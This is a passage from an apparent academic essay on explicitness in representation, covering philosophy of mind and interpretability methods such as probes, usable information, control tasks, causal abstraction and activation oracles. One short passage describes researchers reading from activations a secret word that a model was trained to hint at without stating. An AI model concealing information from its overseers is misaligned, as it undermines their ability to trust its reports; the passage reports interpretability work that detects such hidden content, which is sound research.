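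Kirsh made "quickly" precise by requiring that the system can read the information in *constant time*, meaning that the number of steps has a fixed limit however large the input grows. A computer that has an item's memory address can fetch the item in the same number of steps whether the memory holds a hundred items or a million. If it has to search an unsorted list instead, the number of steps grows with the length of the list.

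He also proposed a graded measure of explicitness, on which a representation encodes a piece of information less explicitly for a given creature the more computation that creature needs to extract it. The numeral "5" encodes the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3,125" does, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still. But for a creature that had memorized the powers of five, the difference between the two roots would nearly disappear, because it could look up the answer to either. Practice has a similar effect, as when an experienced wine taster recognizes at once what a beginner could only work out, if at all.

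How explicit a representation is depends on the information sought as well as on the creature using it. For example, 231 can also be written as 3 × 7 × 11. The factored form makes it easier to tell whether the number is divisible by seven, because one only has to look for a 7. The ordinary numeral makes it easier to tell whether the number is larger than 200, so neither notation is more explicit in general.

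The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley replied that Kirsh had not supported his claim that the everyday notion of explicitness is confused or inconsistent. He also thought the constant-time criterion much too strict, because it would exclude almost every sentence of a natural language. Longer sentences presumably take more steps to understand, yet most people would offer a written sentence as an example of explicit representation. Hadley preferred definitions that respect such intuitions and keep the dispute between classicists and connectionists meaningful.

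Kirsh's example "Police police police police police" offers an answer. The sentence is grammatical, and it means that police whom other police police also police police. Most people can't get this meaning without working hard, so putting something into English doesn't guarantee that it is explicit for an English speaker. Hadley's objection therefore seems right about the cut-off, but it is less of a problem for the graded measure, on which "The shop is open" is highly explicit and the sentence about police is not.

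A cut-off at constant time has another problem in neural networks. GPT-2 small runs the same twelve layers for every token, so anything it works out from a single word's vector takes a fixed number of successive steps. By Kirsh's cut-off, all of it would be explicit in that vector. But the number of layers the network needs to work something out varies, and so does what each component in those layers can compute.

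### A sentence in thirteen numbers

Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical minds can respond to the structure of a sentence because they contain tokens of its parts. In 1990 David Chalmers tested whether a network could respond to that structure without such tokens. He used a type of network that takes the vectors for three words, compresses them into a hidden layer only as wide as one of them, and learns to reproduce all three at the output. The activations of the hidden layer then represent the whole group. Because this vector is as long as the vector for a word, the network can take it as an input when it encodes a longer sentence.

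The sentences were 125 active ones, such as "John love Michael", and their passive versions, such as "Michael is love by John", built from five names and five verbs. Chalmers encoded each sentence as a single vector of thirteen numbers, in which no particular segment stood for John or for loving.

He then trained a second network to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive, without ever giving it the separate words. When the encoder had learned all the sentences, the second network also handled every pair that Chalmers had held back from its training. When the encoder had learned only a random sample of the sentences, it often failed to encode and recover the others. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a later paper, traced these failures mainly to Chalmers's codes for the words, and reported perfect generalization on his original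 sentences.

The experiment shows that a network can act on the difference between subject and object when the vector contains no separate token for either. But Hadley examined six connectionist models, including this one, and concluded that none clearly showed what he called strong systematicity, the ability to handle a word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training. In most of them, every word had probably appeared in every position. Accuracy alone also doesn't establish that the second network dispensed with the words altogether, since it might have recovered something like them in its hidden units.

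In *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), the philosopher Andy Clark drew on both Kirsh and Chalmers. Classicists and connectionists were arguing about whether the mind contains an inner code made of symbols, and Clark thought both sides had neglected the role of processing in settling the matter. He concluded that code and process cannot be separated. A person who inspects Chalmers's thirteen numbers one at a time will not find the subject of the sentence, but the same numbers have enough structure for the second network to exchange subject and object. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the person or the network is right about the code itself.

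Work can also move between a state and its reader. In *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, a commentary on Clark's ideas, Chalmers proposed moving regularities from a system's rules into the form of its representations. If the vectors for similar sentences are related in a regular way, a simple reader can treat them correctly with fewer rules of its own. The improvement from better word codes is a small example. A structuralist can fairly point out that the form of the state made the difference here, but this is compatible with Clark's view that a form is good or bad for some process.

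Clark also suggested that explicitness has two dimensions: how easily a system can use a piece of information and in how many ways. Some people can dial a telephone number with the phone in their hand but can't recite it. They can easily use what they know, but only for one purpose.

### Steiner's objections

Steiner thinks the process view errs in the opposite direction from Fodor's. He argues that explicitness should be a property of the representation, whereas ease of access and variety of use are properties of the system that has it. A theory of access is a theory of what a system explicitly *knows*, rather than what it explicitly represents.

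He finds two consequences of the process view unacceptable. First, the visual system contains many states that serve one narrow purpose and are inaccessible to the rest of the mind. These states have effects, but the view would not count them as explicit because they are not available for varied use. Second, the view makes stored knowledge explicit even while it is idle. Clark, for example, would count knowledge in a network's weights as explicit, since the system can easily unfold it. Steiner wants to distinguish information that a system *could* access at a given moment from information that it *is* accessing.

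Steiner's own definition is that a content is explicit in a system at a time if there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying that content. The structure need not have clear spatial boundaries, and its units can also belong to other vehicles, as long as no other vehicle uses exactly the same units at the same moment. Steiner adds that even if every part of a pattern also belongs to other patterns, the pattern can be identified by when it is active, what it projects to and how it is connected. The last two are relations to whatever lies downstream, so Steiner still requires a distinct structure but no longer explains its distinctness by the state alone.

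*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also seeks a middle position. It sets three conditions for explicit information, keeps a requirement on structure, and treats explicitness as a matter of degree. It draws support from psychology, including Annette Karmiloff-Smith's argument that children often master a skill before they can apply what they have learned to anything else. A theory that allows only "explicit" and "not explicit" does not describe such a child's knowledge well.

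Much of Steiner's case against the process view depends on taking the reader to be a whole person or a whole system. If the reader is a component, a state in the visual system can be explicit for the next stage of vision even if it is useless to the parts that control speech. Likewise, the memory of the person with the telephone number may be explicit for the mechanism that moves the fingers but not for the one that produces speech. Clark's variety of use then becomes the number of components for which the information is explicit.

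Steiner's distinction between stored and current information needs a different answer. A component's weights in GPT-2 small are part of the reader, so they aren't a state that it reads. If explicitness requires a state that the component receives during the current forward pass, unused knowledge in its weights isn't explicit.

### What a state represents, and how easily

A state's reader can matter in two ways, which people easily confuse. It may help to determine what the state represents, as when the digits 10 represent two for one circuit and ten for another. It may also determine how much work it takes to get the information out, as when a reader has to calculate that the fifth root of 3,125 is five. Millikan's theory concerns what a state represents, and Kirsh's measure concerns the work.

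A representation's content and its explicitness can each change without the other. A species of bee could have a dance in which the length of the waggle depends on the distance to the nectar by a convoluted formula, and the watching bees need several minutes of processing before they can set off. On Millikan's theory, this dance can have the same content as the one in Shea's simple version, but on Kirsh's measure it is much less explicit.

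The accidental duplicate of GPT-2 small shows the reverse. Its components need exactly as much computation as the original's to get information from a vector, but on Millikan's theory its states have no content.

Millikan's theory also doesn't imply Kirsh's idea that explicitness depends on ease of access, so that idea needs a separate argument. A consumer whose past successes depended on a state must have been able to use that state somehow, which sets a minimum on readability. But the mapping rule can be arbitrarily complicated, and the theory doesn't limit how long the consumer takes or how many steps it goes through. Kirsh's measure, in turn, compares how hard different pieces of information are to extract, but it doesn't explain why a frog's signal would represent food rather than something small and dark when it carries information about both.

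Neuroscientists run into the same division in practice. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information in a *usable format*, which some decoder could extract, and information that the system *actually uses*, so that it has an effect downstream. They point out that an experiment can establish use without establishing format. Research on frogs identified the neural states that support capturing prey, but researchers still debate the format of those states and exactly what they represent. Conversely, a state can hold relevant information in a usable format even though the rest of the system doesn't use it.

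### A working definition

The two ideas can be combined by requiring both. Let s be a state and C a component that takes it as input. Then s makes a proposition p explicit for C if it meets two conditions:

*Content.* C is a consumer of s, and C's current way of responding to s lets C do its job in the normal way only if p is true.

*Access.* C can respond to s in the way that fits p in a single stage of processing, without anything first converting s into another state.

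The content condition comes from Millikan, and the access condition adapts Kirsh's idea by replacing constant time with stages. Baker and colleagues report that neuroscientists often use "explicit" in much the same way, for information that is accessible after one neurally plausible stage of further processing. In GPT-2 small, a stage is one attention head or one feed-forward block. The definition becomes a matter of degree if we count how many stages of processing p would take.

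If a state meets only the access condition, p is *readable* by C but not explicit for it. The accidental duplicate could meet only this condition. If a state meets only the content condition, it represents p for C but doesn't make it explicit, as with the slow bees. The calculator with the cut wire is another example. Its adding circuit still has the job of adding the number in memory, so the digits keep their content, but they are no longer explicit for that circuit because it can't access them. Fodor would disagree, which counts against the definition for anyone who shares his intuition. The digits would remain explicit for a display that had its own connection to the memory, since it could still show the number.

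### The encrypted file

Baker and colleagues mention that one could regard an encrypted file as representing its original contents only for people who have the key and can use it. Suppose the file encodes only whether a meeting is on Tuesday. Let b be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The sender tosses a fair coin to get a key k, also 1 or 0, and stores c, which is 1 if b and k differ and 0 if they are the same.

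Seeing c without the key doesn't change the probability that the meeting is on Tuesday. If the meeting is on Tuesday, c is 1 when the coin gave 0, and if it is on another day, c is 1 when the coin gave 1. Each happens half the time, so no amount of computation will help. Most real encryption is different because it uses a short key for a long file. With unlimited time, someone could then usually work out the contents from the encrypted file alone, but doing so would take far too long to be practical.

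Someone who holds both c and k has all the information, but whether it is readable still depends on the component. A single unit that multiplies c and k by weights u and v and fires if the sum is greater than a threshold t cannot read it, whatever the weights. The unit should fire when exactly one of the two numbers is 1, so both u and v must be greater than t. It should not fire when both are 0, so t can't be negative. But then u + v is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly fires when both numbers are 1. A feed-forward block with two hidden units can compute the right answer if one unit fires when either number is 1, the other fires only when both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. The block can therefore read from the pair that the meeting is on Tuesday, but the single unit cannot.

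Readability is not enough to make the fact explicit. A decryption program succeeds if it restores the original text, even if that text is wrong about the meeting. Its success doesn't depend on p, so it fails the content condition. A person who reads the decrypted text and turns up on Tuesday succeeds only if p is true, and p is explicit in that text for that person. But p was never explicit in the encrypted file, even for someone with the key. In this respect the working definition is stricter than ordinary talk about what a file contains.

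Some codes cost the right reader nothing. Suppose someone shuffles the 768 numbers of a vector x in GPT-2 small, always in the same order, which amounts to multiplying x by a matrix P. To anyone who compares the shuffled vector with the original, it looks scrambled. But a head that reads x with a matrix W can read the shuffled version equally well if its matrix has been adjusted to match:

W · x = (W · Pᵀ) · (P · x)

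Here Pᵀ puts the numbers back in order and becomes part of the head's own matrix, so the head needs no extra stage. In a network, the weights of the component that reads a code can contain what is needed to decode it. An observer who inspects only the vector cannot tell whether its format is awkward or suits a component elsewhere in the network.

### Objects in the retina

When someone looks at a cup, the signals leaving the retina must contain information about what the object is, because the rest of the visual system has no other source of information about it. Further processing of a signal can preserve or lose information about its source but can't add any, a general result in information theory called the data processing inequality. If representing something only meant carrying information about it, the later stages of vision would at best do nothing useful.

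The later stages change the format. The pattern on the retina changes greatly when the cup turns, moves or falls into shadow, and a bowl in the same place may produce a pattern more similar to the cup's than the same cup does when seen from behind. Further along, in inferotemporal cortex, researchers can read the kind of object from the activity of neurons with a simple decoder.

Baker and colleagues point out that a sufficiently complex decoder could recover an object's identity directly from the retina, and that everyone with normal vision has such a decoder in their head. One could therefore say that a person's retina represents objects for that person, though not for an observer with less computing power. If the consumer is the rest of the brain, the content condition is arguably satisfied too, because reaching for a cup succeeds in the normal way only if a cup is there.

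The access condition excludes the retina because the brain needs many stages to get from the retinal signal to a response specific to cups. Along the way, it builds states from which the object's identity is easier to extract, and in one of these the presence of a cup is explicit for whatever uses that state next. For the first stage after the retina, the signal makes only simpler facts explicit, such as that one spot is brighter than its surroundings. Without the access condition, almost anything would count as explicit almost anywhere, given a large enough consumer.

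### Is it a matter of opinion?

Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people. Whether it is poisonous depends on the animal, but not on anyone's opinion. Explicitness could be relative to a reader in the same way. The weights of GPT-2 small determine whether a given attention head can respond to a given difference between two vectors, regardless of what researchers want.

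Explicitness does depend on opinion when the researcher chooses the reader. Baker and colleagues observe that studies of usable format depend on assumptions about which tasks matter to a system and what kind of decoder it might contain. Two researchers who make different assumptions may both be right about the decoders they have in mind, and the approach can't decide between them. For that, they have to find out which readers the system actually has, which is harder in a brain than in a transformer, whose components and connections can all be inspected.

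Even then, researchers can still choose whether to treat a single head, a pair of heads, or all the later layers together as the component, and the access condition may give different results for each. A head is a fairly natural unit, since it has its own matrices and adds its own output to the stream, but a larger unit is also permissible. Once a researcher has specified the component, though, the answer no longer depends on the researcher. The claim that a fact is "explicit in the network" is incomplete until the component is specified, much as calling a substance "poisonous" is incomplete without saying to which animal.

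The content condition adds another uncertainty. As with the answer sheets, it may be unclear whether training favoured a state for tracking the truth or for tracking an author's opinions. Steiner gives interpreters a larger role here than Millikan does. On his account, we can pick out a pattern of neurons from the others that are firing because of the content we attribute to it. For Millikan, the state's history determines its content, and though that history may be hard to discover, it isn't up to the interpreter.

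Whether a probe can extract a fact from a vector is as objective as whether an attention head can, but the probe's result doesn't show what the head can do. The probe may be more powerful than any component in the next layer, or it may be simpler and miss something that a feed-forward block could detect.

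## How is readability measured, and for which reader?

A large probe may find information in a vector that a small one misses, so a measure of readability has to specify a reader. The most familiar measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, doesn't specify one.

### Information for an ideal reader

Shannon's *mutual information* between a state X and a fact Y is the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the fact:

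I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y), the *entropy* of Y, is the average uncertainty about Y in bits. For a fair coin toss, H(Y) is 1 bit. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X and can do any amount of computation with it.

Because this ideal reader can undo any reversible recoding, such recodings don't change mutual information, and the shuffled vector has exactly as much of it as the original. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that the same holds for a text and its encrypted version under RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Further processing can't increase mutual information either, as the retina example showed.

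Language models make the problem worse. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and related work hold that a model's vectors for a sentence contain as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations in every layer, if we ignore rounding. An ideal reader could then recover the text from any layer, and with it the answer to every question that the text settles. By this measure, no layer would be more explicit than another, and training would make no difference.

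### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the ideal reader with a set of permitted ones, which they call a *predictive family*, V. Each reader f in V takes a state x and returns a probability for each possible answer y. If the true answer is y, the reader pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to y. The penalty is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was a half, and about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred. They then define:

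H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that readers in V can approach

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that readers in V can approach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to answer y after receiving state x, and ∅ means that f receives no state. The last line defines *usable information*, how much the state lowers the penalty for the best readers in the family. Xu and colleagues require that any reader in V can also ignore the state, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) therefore calls it an "observer-relative" generalization of Shannon's measure.

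The arrow in the formula matters because usable information can differ in the two directions. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody has found a fast way to recover them from the product. For readers with realistic computing power, the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product carries about the primes.

Processing can also create usable information. Let V be a family of ordinary text classifiers, X an encrypted message, Y its topic and t the decryption program. Then:

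I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. One trains a reader from V on a sample of states and measures its penalty. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with the flexibility of V and shrinks with the sample size. Researchers do roughly this when they train a probe, with V containing every probe of the same design.

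Usable information is an average over many states, whereas a proposition is explicit in a particular state. *Pointwise* usable information is the version for single cases, and it can be negative. When a storm has stripped the flowers, for example, the bees would do better to ignore the dance, so its pointwise usable information about the nectar would be negative for them.

### Two bits and their product

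Two fair coins are tossed, and the numbers a and b record the results, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The state x holds both numbers, and the proposition p is that they differ. Since p is true half the time, H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who sees both numbers and can compare them has no uncertainty left about p, so the mutual information is 1 bit, its maximum.

Now take a linear logistic reader. It computes a score s = u·a + v·b + c, where it can choose u, v and c freely, and gives p the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A positive score helps when p is true and a negative score helps when p is false. Let m be the score with its sign reversed whenever p is false, so that a larger m is always better. The penalty is then log₂(1 + e^(−m)), and the four equally likely states give:

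| a | b | Do they differ? | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | yes | u − v + c |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −u + v + c |
| +1 | +1 | no | −u − v − c |
| −1 | −1 | no | u + v − c |

The four values of m add up to zero whatever u, v and c are, so the reader can do better on one state only by doing worse on others. Because the penalty curve bends upwards, the losses always outweigh the gains. The average penalty is therefore lowest when every m is zero, where it is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The best reader in this family ignores both numbers and gives p a probability of one half every time, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

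Suppose a layer now adds a third number to the state, the product a·b, which is −1 when the bits differ and +1 when they match. The same kind of reader can put a weight of −k on the product and zero on everything else. Every m is then k, and the usable information is:

1 − log₂(1 + e^(−k))

This is 0.55 bits for k = 1, 0.82 for k = 2 and 0.99 for k = 5, and it approaches 1 bit as k grows. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer.

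A feed-forward block with two hidden units can add the product, just as someone could read the encrypted file using the stored number and the key.

The word "linear" doesn't fully specify a reader. A linear unit with a binary output can be right three times out of four by outputting "they differ" for every state except (+1, +1). If it could also give each output a probability that the values differ, two thirds for "they differ" and zero for "they match", it would get 0.31 bits. A logistic reader gets zero bits because it must use the same score for its decision and its confidence.

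A version of this problem arises in brains. In an experiment in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, two cues jointly determined where an animal would find its reward, just as two bits determine whether they differ. According to the paper, a linear decoder can't get the reward's direction from cells that each respond to one cue, but can get it from cells that respond to particular combinations of the two. It adds that a brain may also decode nonlinearly, in which case it wouldn't need the combination cells for this purpose.

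### Explicit as linearly decodable

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often use a linear decoder as the reader for all purposes, counting information as explicit if the decoder can extract it. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* describes linear decoding as a measure of how explicitly a population of neurons encodes a feature. *DNNBrain*, a software toolbox, applies the same idea to artificial networks. Its developers sorted 4,916 photographs by whether the main object was animate, and trained a linear classifier on each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Accuracy rose with depth, so they concluded that the higher layers encoded more information about animacy.

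One reason to use a linear classifier as the reader is that it computes a weighted sum and compares it with a cut-off, much as a neuron adds up its inputs through synapses of different strengths and fires if the total is high enough. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* justifies its linear decoders as simple models of downstream neurons. Linear decoders also need less data than complex ones. In machine learning, Alain and Bengio argued in 2016 that the purpose of a network is to make information linearly separable for its final layer, so probes should be linear too.

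So the linear standard makes an assumption about the reader, and Baker and colleagues point out that the standard could underestimate or overestimate what a neuron can read. Single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations that a linear decoder cannot. But a neuron usually receives input from only a few of the cells in a population, whereas the decoder can combine all of them.

Both problems arise in GPT-2 small. The output layer is linear up to the step that turns scores into probabilities, so a linear probe is a good stand-in for it. A feed-forward block is not linear. If it receives the two bits and adds their product, it has responded in a single stage to whether they differ, although a linear probe on its input would score zero. By the working definition, the block can already read this difference in its input, not only in its output. A linear probe can also overstate what a single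 attention head can read, because the probe can use the whole vector, including directions that the head's matrices discard.

As with Kirsh's constant-time criterion, a fixed standard makes results easy to compare, but it can't suit every reader.

Even a decoder of the right form may rely on the wrong information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticize what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if researchers can decode something from brain activity, the brain represents it. Linear classifiers applied to brain scans detect the direction of motion better in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than in MT, even though most cells in MT encode that direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. The classifiers seem to use a bias in V1's responses that has little to do with how its cells encode motion.

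### A probe in the shape of an attention head

If the linear reader doesn't suit every component, researchers can match the probe to the component they are studying, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) recommend in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether probes should be simple, to show how easy the information is to extract, or as complex as necessary, to miss nothing. Under the architectural bottleneck principle, a probe that stands in for a component should have that component's architecture, so V contains exactly the functions that such a component could compute. For the output layer, this gives a linear probe, as Alain and Bengio proposed.

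Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads and grammar. A *dependency tree* links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The cat chased the mouse", "cat" and "mouse" both depend on "chased", and each "the" depends on its noun. Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that can compare different words, so a head that used grammar would have to extract the grammar from the vectors it receives.

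Pimentel and colleagues' *attentional probe* has query and key matrices the same size as a real attention head's, and it computes attention weights in the usual way. It finds a tree's probability by multiplying the weights for the tree's links and dividing by the sum of the same product over every possible tree. There are too many trees to add up one by one, but a theorem about graphs gives the total directly. The researchers froze the language model and trained only the probe's two matrices, on sentences whose trees linguists had already marked.

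They tested three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They estimated the mutual information between an English sentence's vectors and its tree at 31.2 bits, enough to pick out one tree from about 2.5 billion equally likely ones. The probe's best results were:

| Model | Layer | Usable information | Share of the 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |
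| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |

For BERT, the missing 3.2 bits are equivalent to the uncertainty among about nine equally likely trees. The 31.2 bits are an estimate from a deeper network, so the percentages are approximate. Results for Basque, Tamil and Turkish were similar. A more restricted probe, which used the same matrix for queries and keys, as in some earlier studies, extracted only 23 bits from the English sentences. A head can compute things that this probe can't, so those studies underestimated what heads could extract.

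The probe did not find most of the information about the syntax trees in an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. A measure of usable information should give this result, even though an ideal reader could have recovered the sentence from the untrained vectors and parsed it. The vectors have the right format for a head only after training.

However, V contains every head of this size, with any query and key matrices, whereas BERT has particular heads with fixed weights. When Pimentel and colleagues put the attention weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, none produced anything strongly resembling syntax trees. They suggest that several heads might each use part of the grammar. The architectural principle therefore gives an upper limit on what a component could extract. To say that a tree is readable *by a given head*, one would have to restrict V much further, to what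 that head's own matrices pass on.

### Has the probe just learned the task?

A flexible probe may succeed by learning to solve the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) invented the *control task* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Dog" might be labelled a verb wherever it appeared. The model can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

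A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real labels right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed accuracy on the real labels.

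The controls can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. This probe scored 74.48% on the control, although other tests suggested that it learned little of the task by itself. The paper doubts that randomness keeps the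 control's answers out of the vectors. The vectors identify the words, and the random labels depend only on the word.

Researchers still use control tasks, in more specific forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states will work when researchers transplant them from a model's written reasoning. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a success above a failure, and the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

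Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, describe a related mistake, the *readout fallacy*. Suppose a network has to estimate a quantity from two noisy signals, and a decoder can recover the best estimate, with its uncertainty, from the hidden layer. The network may not have computed that estimate, because it could have copied the signals unchanged and left the computation to the decoder. They therefore also test whether the hidden layer has discarded the information that the estimate doesn't need. In the trained networks they studied, it had not. This requirement would be too strict for a transformer, where each layer adds to a running vector instead of replacing it. They accept a weaker one, that a simple linear reader can get the estimate while ignoring everything else.

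Control tasks are hard to reconcile with the architectural principle. A feed-forward block in GPT-2 small has many more hidden units than Hewitt and Liang's probes, so a probe with the block's architecture would probably memorize random labels even better. It could still be a good model of the block, which could memorize them too. When selectivity is low, we learn little about the state from the probe's accuracy, because the reader does much of the computation. Whether the real block does that computation is a separate question, which depends on what its training objective favored.

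### When the map does the work

Researchers can also alter a state instead of decoding it, and see whether the network's output changes as expected. The network's own later layers are then the reader, but Sutter and colleagues show that the problem remains if researchers can use any translation they like between the state and the fact.

*Causal abstraction* is a method for testing whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. Consider a sentence that begins "Juana and Kristi found a mango" and ends "Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". One possible algorithm stores only whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Replacing that stored fact with the one from a sentence in which the first person gives would make the algorithm output "Kristi".

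To look for this fact in a network, researchers train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are meant to hold the fact. They replace the values of those coordinates with the values from the other sentence, translate the result back into activations, and let the network continue. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

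Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. The proof requires that different inputs give different activations in every layer and that every layer have some activations that lead to each possible output, along with some technical conditions. This works because the map can compute the algorithm's answer from activations that preserve the input, then set the activations to ones that produce that answer.

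The experiments used Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The largest model learns the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step, including before training began. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

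Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem alone doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. But they tested their trained maps on examples outside the training data, so the danger is practical as well.

An untrained transformer has readers but no consumers, so a method that finds the algorithm in one has not found a consumer. Here the map computed the algorithm, and the random layers only carried the result to the output. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a linear map may miss information the network encodes in other ways, while an unrestricted map can find any algorithm in any network. They see no principled way to choose between the two. Reader-relativity suggests a way to choose. A map that tests whether a state makes a fact available to a particular component should do no more computing than that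 component could. An eight-layer map would then be too powerful to test what a single feed-forward block can read, although a strictly linear map might be too weak.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort claims about representation into three levels, and the methods above can be sorted the same way. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, which mutual information measures. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that the system could use. Usable information, linear decoders and the attentional probe are meant to measure this. At Level 3, the state must affect what happens downstream, so researchers have to intervene to test for it.

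The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, illustrates the difference between the levels. Its activity carries information about faces, which is enough for Level 1. At Level 2, linear decoders can detect from scans of it whether someone is looking at a face, but they identify the individual more easily from a region further along the visual pathway. The evidence for Level 3 is that electrical stimulation of the area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

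Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research questions. They mention an informal poll at a 2024 conference in which some researchers said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and none said the reverse.

The working definition of explicitness draws on Levels 2 and 3. Its access condition resembles Level 2, except that the reader is an actual component rather than a decoder the researcher chose. Its content condition needs something like Level 3, since a component that ignored the state could hardly have the job of acting on it. Neither level includes the history that gives a component its job. Usable information belongs to Level 2, so it can support only the claim that a proposition is readable.

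### Is a probe a consumer?

A probe takes a state as input, so it passes the input test. It arguably passes the success test too, because its job is to give the right label, and it can do that in the normal way only if the state tracks the facts. But researchers normally freeze the network before they train a probe, so the state doesn't adapt to the probe, and the probe fails the training test. Unlike a bee, which has the function of informing other bees, the layer that produced the state doesn't have the function of informing the probe.

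A probe would become a genuine consumer if developers added its output to the loss and continued training the network. Back-propagation would then pass corrections through the probe to the layers below it, and those layers would acquire the function of producing states that the probe can use. But the probe would be part of a new system, so its success would not show what the original network represented.

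Baker and colleagues allow for *external users* such as scientists, and note that a state's content can change with its user. For example, an authentication system might use someone's brain waves only to identify them, whatever the waves represented in the brain. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, go further and define what a state represents by what a chosen procedure recovers from it. They cite Millikan's consumers as an inspiration, but their procedure needs no function or history. In most of their experiments, the procedure searches for the input whose activations best match the given ones. In VGG19, an image network, this search recovered pictures accurately even after the researchers had heavily distorted the activations of the lower and middle layers. The search has access to all the layers below the state and can try one input after another, which no later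 layer can do. Their results therefore show how robustly the activations preserve the picture, but not what the next layer gets from them.

The most powerful outside readers are language models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. One oracle read the activations of a model trained to play a game in which it gives hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the purpose of the game.

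An oracle is an entire language model, so it can process the state it receives in many stages. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and then answers from that text, as any good reader of English could. This is the readout fallacy with a much more capable decoder. The oracle has learned to use activations that weren't shaped for it, so, like a probe, it isn't their consumer. Some part of the model that plays the game must depend on the word "tree", since its hints are about trees, but the oracle's answer doesn't show which components read the word, or from which state.

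## Do later layers read what researchers can decode?

The largest possible reader of a state in a transformer is everything that comes after it. For the vector that leaves the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, this means six more layers and the output layer. If none of them responds to a fact that a probe can find in the vector, the fact has no consumer inside the network and isn't explicit for any part of it. To test whether this happens, researchers have trained networks on tasks that don't require a certain fact, and have removed or changed facts inside trained networks.

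### Facts that a network doesn't need

Some of the early evidence comes from networks much smaller than today's language models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An animal barked" follows from "A dog barked". They kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, roughly 70,000 of about 393,000. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help a network choose between answers, so training put no pressure on any component to act on it. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs from the full collection, where tenses varied.

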